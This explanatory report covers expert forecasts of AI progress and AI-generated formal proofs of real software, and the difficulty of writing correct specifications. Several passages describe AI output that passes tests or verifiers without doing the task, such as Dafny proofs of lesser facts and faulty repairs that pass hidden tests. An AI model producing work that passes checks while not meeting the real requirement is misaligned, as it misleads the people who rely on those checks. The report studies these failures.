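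The reply explains how someone who expects AI progress to stagnate could answer the question, but the answers don't distinguish that person from someone who expects the slow scenario to come true as written. Hobbs and colleagues avoided this problem in their OECD scenarios by treating stalled progress and slower progress as separate possibilities.

The slow scenario required AI to get much better at software work, though Murphy and colleagues described it as a plateau at "close-to-current levels". If freelance jobs were as easy for AI as METR's test tasks, doing half of all eight-hour jobs would take almost two doublings of GPT-5's August 2025 time horizon. Freelance jobs are probably harder, so the scenario required at least that much improvement.

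The meaning of "slow" has also changed since the panel first answered. By February 2026, the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was already longer than a working day. The slow scenario for 2030 might now be met with almost no further progress in coding but considerable progress in household robots.

### What the panel shows about stagnation

LEAP's scenario answers set an upper limit on how likely each expert considers a plateau, but they don't show how many experts expect one. Experts who thought AI might stagnate should have counted that possibility under "slow", the closest option. Half of the AI industry and policy staff surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave the slow scenario 30% or less, so they presumably considered stagnation no more likely than that. The quarter who gave it at least 60% may include both people who firmly expect a plateau and people who expect AI to improve modestly.

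A question from the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, is more informative because it concerns a measurable ability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. Experts also forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success at the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began.

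The two medians imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours is another 1.2 doublings, and if that takes until 2030, each doubling takes two and a half to just over three years. The medians come from separate questions, so no single expert necessarily holds both views. Still, the typical expert seems to have expected the recent trend to continue for a few months and then slow considerably. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to the year-end forecast of 3.4 hours.

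### Disagreement among the experts

Mathematics divided the panel more than most subjects. In the second wave, experts estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which people had solved only one. For 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the top quarter of experts gave at least 50% and the bottom quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the median estimate was 60%, while a quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. AI solved one of the problems in September 2026.

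Forecasts about medicine were at least as far apart. The top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

Murphy and colleagues also found that 51% of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. About half of the variation would therefore remain even if every expert adopted the average opinion.

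Experts who agree about AI's abilities can also disagree about their effects. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of the US economy under each scenario. They found that long-term forecasts differed mainly because experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% around 2050, compared with 5.3% for the AI industry and policy staff.

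### The reasons forecasters gave

The economists who expected growth to stay near its historical rate cited slow adoption, an aging population, possible infrastructure shortages and the decades that earlier technologies took to change the economy. Shortages could hold back AI itself, but most of the other reasons concern what happens after a capable system exists, so an economist can expect impressive AI without expecting faster growth.

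Forecasters had a similar argument about health. In the tenth wave, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, the median expert predicted 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. According to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, many forecasters doubted that new treatments would make much difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting existing ones. More hopeful forecasters thought AI could reduce the poverty too.

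Governments might also delay access to new systems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Experts who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. Those who expected a later one argued that governments have less reason to step in when companies voluntarily hold back dangerous models. They added that governments usually regulate how people use a technology and rarely block its release.

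Short summaries can distort these explanations. After the institute published its fifth wave in February 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the accompanying blog post made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI beating them at forecasting, while the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment maintains the list of superforecasters, so it has an interest in how people see them.

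### Whether the groups converged

In the eighth wave, LEAP repeated a question from its first wave for the first time. Members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

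| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The comparison covers only people who answered both times, so a change in membership can't explain the shift. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. The public shifted much less, and the gap between it and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels.

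Experts also came to agree more about the most likely outcome. The share whose first choice was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. But among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. These forecasts were about AI's importance, not its speed, so they don't show whether members had changed their minds about the three scenarios for 2030.

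Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on two other questions in the same wave, although in 2025 they had generally expected slightly less progress than experts. Their median date for eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

The other question was about AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Because the 2050 forecast depends on that assumption, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%),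 and the chance reaches 50% only after that.

The public was still the outlier in the ninth wave, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

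## The 2026 survey of formal methods experts

AI Impacts drew its respondents from AI venues, and LEAP has no separate group for formal methods, so neither project shows how people who prove software correct see the future of AI. RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, addressed the subject more directly in a June 2026 report by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving, which includes a survey of 23 experts. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a discussion page that shares the report's title, the aim was to find out whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

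That infrastructure includes chips, operating systems and the software that runs a trained model for many users at once. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone, a project that shows what a proof about such infrastructure might cover. Software that serves a language model takes many shortcuts to save time. For example, it stores its work on a piece of text and reuses that work when another request begins with the same words, and it adds new requests to a batch while older ones are still running. The Keystone team, which includes researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, wants to prove that a fast system with all these shortcuts still gives the results that a plain mathematical description of the model requires.

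Whether anyone can afford such proofs depends largely on how good AI becomes at writing them, so RAND's question is partly about AI progress. An expert who expects AI to stagnate has reason to answer differently from one who expects automated coders by 2030.

### What 23 experts can show about a profession

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12 of 23 experts (52%) expect AI to write most proofs about software by 2030. Even if the 23 were a random sample of the profession, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 71%. Chosen experts are not a random sample, and the error from how they were chosen could be larger than the sampling error. People who agree to discuss how formal methods might secure AI have probably thought about it more than their colleagues and may be more hopeful about it.

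Comparisons between fields are even weaker. If 8 of 12 AI researchers and 5 of 11 formal methods experts held a particular view, the shares would be 67% and 45%. A gap at least that large would appear about 40% of the time by chance even if the view were equally common in both fields.

A small survey is better at showing which opinions exist than how common they are. A random group of 23 has a 91% chance of including at least one person with a view held by a tenth of the profession, and about a 50% chance for a view held by 3%. If one respondent expects a plateau and another expects machines to replace engineers, both positions have at least one informed supporter. A researcher can also ask 23 people for their reasons at a length that would be impractical with the 2,778 in the AI Impacts survey.

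RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (August 2026) has a different purpose but draws on a similar number of experts. It is based on a literature review and discussions with more than two dozen people in academia, industry and government. It recommends a series of technical meetings, in cycles of four to six weeks, where practitioners would examine what AI can currently do and write guidance for infrastructure operators. Cycles this short make sense only if AI's capabilities may change within months.

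### Which proofs are worth attempting

Proofs have taken so much work that expectations about AI affect which verification projects people choose. The standard example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its proof took 25 person-years for 8,700 lines of code.

At seL4's rate, a team of ten would need 29 years to verify a program of 100,000 lines, assuming the effort grows in proportion to length. A team that expects no help from AI should therefore choose a smaller program. If AI already makes the work ten times faster, the proof would take just under three years and may be worth starting. But if the team expects AI to make the work a hundred times faster a year from now, it could wait a year, finish the proof in about three and a half months, and still be done sooner than if it had started at today's speed. So very optimistic expectations can be a reason to delay writing proofs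 and spend the year on other things, such as deciding what the program should do.

The case against waiting is that attackers have the same AI. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay for philanthropic funders, warns that a teenager with a few hundred dollars may soon be able to carry out attacks that only a state could have managed in 2018. In January, its author tried and failed to hack several targets with leading models. Later, using a newer model built for security work, the author found confirmed flaws in four of five popular formal methods tools, including Rocq. These were soundness flaws, meaning the tools could accept a false proof.

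The essay argues in the most detail for choosing projects differently. Researchers designed today's formal methods for a world in which either an algorithm finds a proof by itself or a graduate student writes it by hand, so they concentrated on problems narrow enough for full automation and were afraid of theorems that might take a PhD student more than a year to prove. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, that trade-off is much less valuable, according to the essay.

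| Type of work | If proofs remain expensive | If proofs become cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Logics limited to questions that an algorithm can always settle | A main route to automatic proof | Low priority |
| Better tools for checking simplified models of a system | Useful for many designs | Low priority; prove the real system instead |
| Verified compilers for every programming language | Far too much work | A sensible goal |
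| A proof that a product like Microsoft Word resists a whole class of attack | Hardly worth considering | A suitable task for many AI agents |
| Libraries of specifications that fit many programs | Useful | More useful, because writing specifications takes up more of the remaining work |
| Checking the proof tools themselves | Useful | Essential, because nobody can assume that the AI writing the proofs is trustworthy |

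The right-hand column follows the essay, and the middle column states the assumption the essay argues against. A funder who is unsure about AI progress could favor the items in the last two rows, which are worthwhile either way.

Some formal verification projects remain unattractive however fast AI improves. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls it a "nonstarter" to prove things about the learned part of an AI system, but considers it promising to strengthen the ordinary software around it. Similarly, the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, is "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified software, but ridicules a proposal that companies should prove synthetic DNA safe for humans, because biologists don't yet know enough to state what such a proof would have to show.

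This last idea had wide support by mid-2026. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, suggests that AI coding agents could make formal verification feasible for many infrastructure components. The British program that funds Keystone already assumes this. It asks teams for production-quality components with proofs of their main security properties, a goal that would be out of reach without AI.

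### Irving's predictions

Irving, one of the four authors of RAND's June report, expects much more than that, and soon. In June 2026 Irving gave each of three results a probability of more than 80% by the end of 2027:

- proofs of clang and gcc, the two compilers that translate much of the world's C code into instructions for a processor
- a proof of memory safety in Linux, meaning that the operating system never reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch
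- a proof of an entire chip

All three predictions would go far beyond earlier work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* lists the landmarks of the field, including seL4 and the verified C compiler CompCert, and notes that each took expert teams years. CompCert's builders also designed it to be proved correct, whereas clang, gcc and Linux have grown for decades without a proof, and Linux alone has tens of millions of lines of code. But memory safety is a much narrower property than the full correctness that the seL4 team proved, so the Linux prediction is less extreme than its line count suggests.

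Each of the three results has an estimated probability of just over 80%, but if they were independent, the chance of all three could be as low as 51%. The chance is likely to be higher than that. The results are probably not independent, since an AI that could verify a compiler would also help with a chip.

The predictions may conflict less than they seem to with the forecast of LEAP's median expert, who in spring 2026 did not expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success until 2030. People can divide a large proof into thousands of small ones, and a proof assistant rejects every faulty attempt. If an AI has a 20% chance of proving a given step and each attempt is independent, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Ordinary software tasks seldom have such a reliable check. Irving's forecasts could therefore come true while AI remains unreliable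 at much of an engineer's job, as in the OECD's variant of the stall in which AI improves at coding and theorem proving but little else.

Someone also has to be willing to pay for the proofs, and a commercial market is forming, at least for chips. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that the startup Harmonic has raised $295 million and that chipmakers, including Nvidia, are testing its AI agent, which supports a language for designing chips. As of December 2026, Irving's deadline is more than a year away.

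Optimism about AI and proof has some precedent. A supporter of verification, commenting on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, reported that several experts expected AI to reach human PhD level at theorem proving by 2026. At the time, the best open-source AI prover was a model from August 2024. AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, so those experts were not too optimistic about mathematics. Success in mathematics may not carry over fully to software. The funding essay points out that a mathematical proof tends to be deep and rest on few assumptions, while a security proof is often shallow but very wide, with many assumptions about one specific system.

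### Chlipala's case for starting again

Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who has worked on verified software for many years, responded in the essay's comments. Chlipala is relatively optimistic that defenders can withstand AI-enabled attacks, especially if they regularly regenerate all their code using the latest methods. But Chlipala worries that in a rush, defenders would spend their effort on "hardening rickety conventional code bases" and miss the chance to develop software in a better way.

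The essay's author asked how anyone would know which properties of the old software to preserve. Much of that knowledge exists only in old emails and bug reports, and even the people who use a program may not know everything it does. Chlipala replied that this problem won't matter much in the long term, using the example of software that controls one process in a nuclear power plant. The engineers who designed it decades ago relied on experience that few people have today, so reconstructing its requirements would be dangerous. But AI could redesign the whole plant to meet a simpler specification, which is to produce electricity safely.

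Another commenter agreed that specifications are easy if one picks the right boundary. Few people could write a full specification of Linux, but a sandbox, which keeps a program from affecting the rest of a computer, needs only a one-sentence specification: no program inside can write to a file outside.

The sandbox example works with today's technology, but the power plant example depends on a forecast of AI progress. An AI that can redesign a nuclear plant belongs in the OECD's accelerating scenario. If progress stalls or slows, engineers will have to keep the old plants running and someone will have to reconstruct those requirements. Chlipala and the essay's author both expect AI to change the field, but much of their disagreement about where the difficulty lies depends on how fast AI will advance.

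Chlipala doesn't seem to think human experts will soon become unnecessary, either. In the same discussion, Chlipala offered to bet that single university research groups in the United States currently train more well-prepared people for this work than all AI safety fellowships combined, and urged funders to support those groups.

### How skeptical the field is

According to the essay, many leaders of the field have doubts about AI. It names six of the most senior people in or near formal methods, including Moshe Vardi, Kathleen Fisher and Byron Cook, and predicts that such people will "often be AI-skeptical". It says some worry that AI-related work could produce sloppy research and so damage their reputations. It describes many of the somewhat younger leaders as "also quite AI-skeptical", in a passage that names Chlipala among others. The established organizations it lists as seeming less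 convinced by AI include the research company Galois, NASA's formal methods group and Amazon's automated reasoning group. The firms it considers more convinced are mostly newer, such as Harmonic, Math Inc. and Theorem.

This is one well-connected person's impression, formed while considering whom a funder could hire, and it doesn't record what each of these people believes. Some of them have engaged publicly with AI. Fisher and Cook discussed combining AI with formal methods in *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. Fisher also gave a talk called "The convergence of AI, cyber, and formal methods" in April 2026, according to the program of the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026). By then Fisher had joined ARIA, the British agency behind the program that funds Keystone. Such work makes it less convincing to label the whole group "skeptical",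 though it doesn't prove that anyone in it expects rapid progress.

Galois fits the label even less well. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a joint project with Math Inc. to verify critical software with the help of AI. A RAND center conceived and funded the project. Galois expects AI to shorten verification "from person-years to person-days", but says the partners still have to prove this at scale. The company has a commercial reason to be hopeful. Still, it is now testing the same idea as Math Inc., although the essay puts Galois in the less convinced group and Math Inc. in the more convinced one.

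The critics who have given their reasons mostly doubt what a proof can achieve, and say less about how fast AI will improve. Inc. Russia reports the views of several. Will Wilson, who heads the software testing company Antithesis, points out that a mathematical proof can't protect against failing hardware or mistakes by users. Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further faults in the verified code. Those faults are evidence even though Wilson sells testing, an alternative to proof. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, considers verification an important defense against cyberattacks but doesn't think it will solve every problem.

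June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the company Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI write the specifications as well as the proofs may feel safer than they are. This danger could grow as AI improves, because people would have less reason to look at the specifications themselves. Andronick and Klein could therefore expect very fast progress and still advise caution.

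None of these four critics predicts stagnation in the views that Inc. Russia reports, so they should not be counted among those who expect AI to stall. The FAR.AI speaker doubts several proposed uses of formal methods, but we can't infer from this how capable the speaker expects AI to become.

### People and firms that changed their minds

The trading firm Jane Street says it long considered formal methods too laborious even for its most critical software, citing the seL4 proof, which needed about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Coding agents took the firm "from being skeptical to being excited", and it is now building a formal methods team. It hopes to make the methods as useful in everyday programming as modern type systems, which catch many errors before a program runs. Jane Street's view is stronger evidence than that of a startup that sells verification, since Jane Street would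 be spending its own money on a tool for its own use.

A researcher returned to proof and joined the Keystone project because of AI, and that return prompted *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks, and for years it was a more practical way to find faults than proof.

*AI with Authority* reports an even larger change in one person's work. Its author, who directed a group of AI agents, concludes that verification used to be extra work but now makes it possible to use code produced at AI speed. The author does not claim that others would get the same result, and an engineer without training in formal methods might well not.

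All of these people and firms became more optimistic, but that doesn't show that the whole field did. A firm that starts a new team has a reason to announce it, especially if it wants to hire, while a skeptic who tries an AI prover and remains unimpressed has little reason to publish anything.

Even a field that agreed about AI might adopt it slowly. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued in December 2025 that verification would soon become vastly cheaper and enter mainstream use, and that culture would then hold it back more than technology. Earlier surveys of formal methods experts give this some support. The experts ranked engineers' lack of training, the steep learning curve, academic tools that nobody maintains professionally, and a poor fit with how companies design products among the main barriers in industry. An AI that writes proofs makes the learning curve less important, but companies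 would still have to change how they design products.

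## AI-written proofs of real software

Formal methods experts who disagree about AI tend to argue from the same evidence. Proving even a small program correct used to take years, and for some programs AI has cut that to months or less. Optimists expect similar gains in the rest of software engineering. Skeptics reply that a computer can check a proof but can't check most of what engineers do, so success with proofs is weak evidence about the rest of their work.

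### The cost of proof by hand

The seL4 kernel, which took 25 person-years of work, is the usual example of how laborious these proofs used to be. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It leaves out 600 lines of low-level assembly code and the code that starts the machine. The proof is 200,000 lines long and written in the proof assistant Isabelle.

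The 25 person-years include design, documentation and programming, and much of the time went into new tools. The kernel proof took about 12 person-years. Kleppmann uses a total of 20 person-years, or half a working day per line of code, and guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

Changing verified software requires more proof work. Donaldson (2026), the researcher who went back to proof for the Keystone project, notes that the seL4 team needed about a person-year to verify the kernel again after adding one feature. Three critics of formal verification predicted this problem in 1979. They wrote that a fanatical researcher might spend two or three years on a proof if the program stayed the same, but that real programs keep changing. Larger systems may also take disproportionately more work. One study of seL4 and other big projects suggests that the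 length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a statement twice as long needs a proof four times as long.

### Why proof suits AI

A proof assistant rejects every faulty proof, so an AI can suggest hundreds of candidates, and its mistakes waste only time and computing power. Donaldson noticed a sharp improvement in the leading models of late 2025 and used one to complete a sizable proof in Lean, which he had never used before.

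The proof assistant is also useful for training because it checks a model's proofs without human help. If a model writes 64 proofs of the same statement and Lean accepts three, the developers adjust the model to make it more likely to write proofs like those three. They then repeat the process with thousands of other statements. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article from autumn 2026, that AI systems learned in this way to write the proofs behind their recent successes in mathematics.

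Ordinary programming has no equally reliable signal. Developers usually judge AI-written code by running tests, and *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the tests miss. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and 85.0% of its repairs passed hidden tests. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which a repair behaved differently from the known correct one, and found none for only 58.2% of the repairs. Training on the tests alone would have rewarded the faulty repairs that passed as much as the good ones.

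Verified software could provide a better signal, but only where specifications exist. Metz reports that training AI to verify code is much harder than training it on mathematics, because someone first has to define how each application should behave, while the rules of mathematics have been settled for centuries.

AI has nevertheless had an early success with ordinary software. In February, a general-purpose AI with no special training in proof translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean, according to *Lean*, a talk by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026). The translation passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. De Moura said nobody had expected this to be possible yet. But the proof applies only to the Lean version, not to the C code that millions of computers run.

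### The WireGuard handshake

The joint project of Galois and Math, Inc. concerns the handshake code in Linux's version of WireGuard, which is already in use. WireGuard is software for virtual private networks, which carry encrypted traffic over the public internet. Before any traffic flows, two computers perform a handshake, exchanging a few messages to confirm each other's identity and agree on secret keys. The code for this is about 1,200 lines long. At half a day per line, verifying it by hand would take one person 600 working days, or nearly three years. Galois hopes that AI can reduce this to days or weeks.

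The partners want to prove that the code follows the WireGuard protocol and is memory safe. Such a proof usually specifies what must be true before each function runs and what will be true afterward. The prover then shows that if a function's starting conditions hold, the final conditions will too, and that every function that calls it meets those starting conditions.

Galois is working in Rocq with VST, a mature set of tools for reasoning about C programs. Math, Inc. is attempting the same proof in Lean, where the tools are newer, and hopes to improve them along the way. If the Rocq proof succeeds and the Lean proof fails, the likely cause of the failure is missing tools rather than a weakness of the AI.

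Neither partner appears to have published a result by early December 2026. They have promised either a finished proof or a detailed account of where the tools, methods or AI fell short. So far, the project is evidence that experienced verifiers consider such a proof worth attempting. The handshake is also a favorable test case because it is short and the protocol already has a specification.

### Two projects with results

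In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report that they have already completed a larger project, using AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system used for teaching at MIT. One of their theorems says that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed error messages. The proof had to cover everything underneath, including the file system, several processor cores working at once, and power failures at any moment.

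| | seL4, by hand | xv6, with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, with a proof for 7,500 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines, a fifth of them generated by simple tools |
| Effort | About 25 person-years in total, 12 of them for the kernel proof | Two researchers over 102 days, with 2,153 hours of AI running time |
| Updating the proof | About a person-year for one new feature | Typically 35 minutes of AI time for a new version |

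The two researchers spent less than one person-year, even if they both worked every day. They paid under $3,000 for AI subscriptions and also rented cloud computers. The AI's proof has about ten times as many lines per line of code as seL4's, but this matters little when nobody has to read it.

The comparison favors AI in some ways. The seL4 team had to invent many of its tools, whereas the MIT researchers could build on an existing logic for concurrent programs, and one of them, Kaashoek, co-wrote xv6. Most of the updates to xv6 only moved code in memory, and the slowest, which included a new check, took 12 hours. In other ways xv6 was the harder target, because nobody had designed it with proof in mind and the proof covers the compiled program on a detailed model of the processor. The project found ten bugs in the kernel, one in a user program, and two in the processor model and its tools.

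The researchers typed at least 6,058 instructions, about 60 a day. They found the agents poor at choosing abstractions. When the agents reached the file system, they tried to reason about the raw contents of disk blocks and got stuck. They could finish only after the researchers made them describe the disk in terms of files and directories. Several times an agent kept producing intermediate results for days without getting closer to the goal. Kaashoek and Zeldovich concluded that in each case they had not fully understood the problem themselves. They threw the work away and started again with a more precise goal.

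Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar division of labor for software with far more users. People review the formal versions of cryptographic standards and the main properties to prove, while AI agents write the proofs. The first release includes complete proofs for two algorithms in preview versions of Windows. SHA3 computes digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer should not be able to find. Both algorithms have published standards, so Microsoft's team did not have to decide what the code should do.

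### A correct proof of the wrong specification

The online shop's cancel button shows what can go wrong without such a standard. Let *p* be the price the customer paid and *r* the total refunded so far. Each press of the button runs a program that pays out *p*, so the new total is *r* + *p*. The shop's engineer specifies that every press must refund exactly the price of the order, which means that for every *p* and *r*, the new total must equal *r* + *p*. The program does this, so the proof takes one line and the proof assistant accepts it.

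A customer who paid $40 and presses the button twice receives $80. The proof is correct, because both presses met the specification. But the shop wanted the total refund to equal the price however often the customer presses. The specification should have required the new total to be *p* whenever *r* is between 0 and *p*.

The proof assistant would have rejected the program under this specification, since *r* + *p* equals *p* only when *r* is 0. The engineer could then change the program to pay out *p* − *r*, which would make the new total *r* + (*p* − *r*) = *p*. The first press would pay $40 and the second nothing. But somebody has to think of the second press before writing this specification, because the proof assistant can't supply that case.

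Valid proofs also miss faults in serious projects. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One component, which encodes data for a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, was correct for only one of the scheme's several settings. The proof was valid, but nobody had specified the property that would have exposed the fault. Faults of this kind were found only through checks weaker than proof, such as tests with known answers, trials with other software, and people reading the specifications.

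Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly missed a similar problem. Their theorem that the xv6 file system survives crashes assumed that the computer restarted with a brand-new disk after every power failure, so it did not cover the files a crash might damage. An agent had noted this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They found out near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to archive the work and it replied that crash safety wasn't finished.

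### The argument from missing specifications

Skeptics consider such errors a sign of a deeper problem. A prompt like "let customers cancel their orders" doesn't specify what should happen if a customer presses the button twice, paid with a voucher, or cancels after the parcel has shipped. Working out requirements has long been one of the hardest parts of software engineering. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Programmers normally work out what they want while writing the code, and they lose that opportunity if AI writes it.

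Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that verifying the gcc compiler would be absurdly expensive but that people basically know how to do it. Verifying a web browser is a different kind of problem, because nobody can say precisely what a browser should do. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and small kernels are easier to verify because, unlike most software, they have a clear boundary with the outside world and users who agree on their purpose.

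The PDF file format has an official standard, but many PDF files break it, and every PDF reader repairs them in its own way so that customers don't complain. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of the format, but the result neither matched what existing readers do nor established what they should do.

Old software raises the same difficulty. Clients who ask Galois to verify a large system may describe it in two slides or in 7,000 pages of prose. When the verifiers find that the system contradicts the document, the client may reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that the company changed the behavior six months ago. The article comes from a firm that earns money from formal methods, so the firm's doubts carry more weight than a testing vendor's would.

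Galois thinks that AI may soon make proofs easy to produce. It expects that people would then quickly verify every compiler and small kernel, and then get stuck. Irving's predictions about compilers, Linux and chips could therefore all come true and the skeptics could still be right, since some properties, such as memory safety, have a short specification that applies to almost any program.

### Three replies

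Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move from the proof to the specification, but regards this as progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. That is clearly true for a compiler or an encryption algorithm, but it may not be for a browser, since nobody has written an adequate specification of one.

Chlipala's answer to the problem of old software was to specify a whole system only at its outer boundary. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* explains why this can work, using two of Chlipala's projects as examples. One is a garage door that opens over the internet, and its proof must show that only the holder of a secret key can open it. The system also has intermediate specifications for the programming language, the compiler and the processor's instructions, any of which might contain errors. But if the proof of the whole system succeeds,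 none of those errors can affect who opens the door, so an auditor needs to trust only the specifications at the top and bottom.

The xv6 project supports this argument. The agents wrote about 85,000 lines of specifications for individual functions and related definitions, and the researchers could check them less carefully because mistakes tended to make the final proof fail. For example, two parts of the kernel sent text to the console, and each had its own proof. When the researchers tried to combine the proofs, Rocq rejected the result because each proof assumed that its part of the kernel had sole control of the device. The conflict was a real bug that could have lost text.

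But the boundary still needs care. The crash theorem's false assumption concerned the disk's state at startup, which is part of that boundary, and Rocq could not detect that the assumption was unrealistic. For many applications, the boundary is also where people disagree about what the software should do.

The third reply is that AI can write the specifications too. Ma and colleagues tested this on their 500 problems. The AI solved 85.0% without a formal specification and about 95% when given a correct one. When it had to write its own specification first, it solved between 83.8% and 85.6%, about the same as without one.

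Some of the gain from the correct specifications came from information that the AI would not normally have. An AI system with access to the known repairs had written the specifications, and they showed which parts of the program to change. Knowing only where to make the change raised the success rate to 88.2%, and having the full specification raised it by about seven more percentage points.

In a separate test, the AI wrote specifications from the problem description and the project's existing code, and AI judges approved only 56% of them. The specifications were usually right about the functions they described, but more than four in ten left out part of what the user had asked for. The AI's own specifications failed the audit in 92% of the problems it didn't solve and in 51% of those it did. Ma and colleagues treat the judges' verdicts as evidence, not proof, but the pattern suggests that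 the AI often doesn't understand the whole request.

AI models can write worse specifications when the existing code contains mistakes. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models had to write specifications for faulty programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received a valid specification that matched the original requirement. When a faulty program passed its specification, it was usually because the model had copied the mistake into the specification.

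Specifications can also come from existing tests. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a project, OSS-Verify, that turns the fuzz tests of open-source libraries into specifications. A fuzz test calls the library's functions in one particular order, so the resulting proof doesn't cover programs that call them in a different order. *Pre-QED* tries to cover those programs too by describing every permitted order.

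Most of an AI system's programs can therefore pass a verifier even when few have been proved to do their task. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examined an AI system that solved short programming exercises in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% came with a proof tied to an actual specification of the task. In some of the others, Dafny assumed that the program would give the expected answers and proved lesser facts, such as that the program always finishes.

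### From proofs to whole engineers

How much the xv6 result should change a forecast depends on which other futures the forecaster considers possible. A forecaster might give AI a 30% chance of replacing software engineers by 2030, and think a result like xv6 was 90% likely if AI is on that path. If the other 70% goes to a future in which AI is close to its limits in all technical work, and such a result had only a 10% chance in that future, the forecaster should raise the 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%.

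But the other 70% could be a future in which AI becomes excellent only at work that a computer can check, as in the OECD's variant of stalled progress. If a result like xv6 had a 70% chance in that future, the forecaster's estimate should rise only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49), or about 36%. The numbers are invented, but they show how two careful experts can draw very different conclusions from the same proof.

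The second comparison is closer to the actual dispute, since few of the skeptics deny that AI can write proofs. The proof projects show that AI can sustain intricate work for months when it has a precise goal and a reliable check, which is strong evidence against the view that it can handle only short, simple tasks. They provide less evidence about whether AI can choose the goal, divide up a problem, or notice that a theorem is useless, and people did most of that in the xv6 project.

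Missing specifications limit what anyone can prove, but they don't show that engineers are safe from automation. Human engineers built browsers and PDF readers without formal specifications, by guessing, asking colleagues and fixing what went wrong. An AI that did these things equally well could replace them, even if nobody ever proved its work correct.

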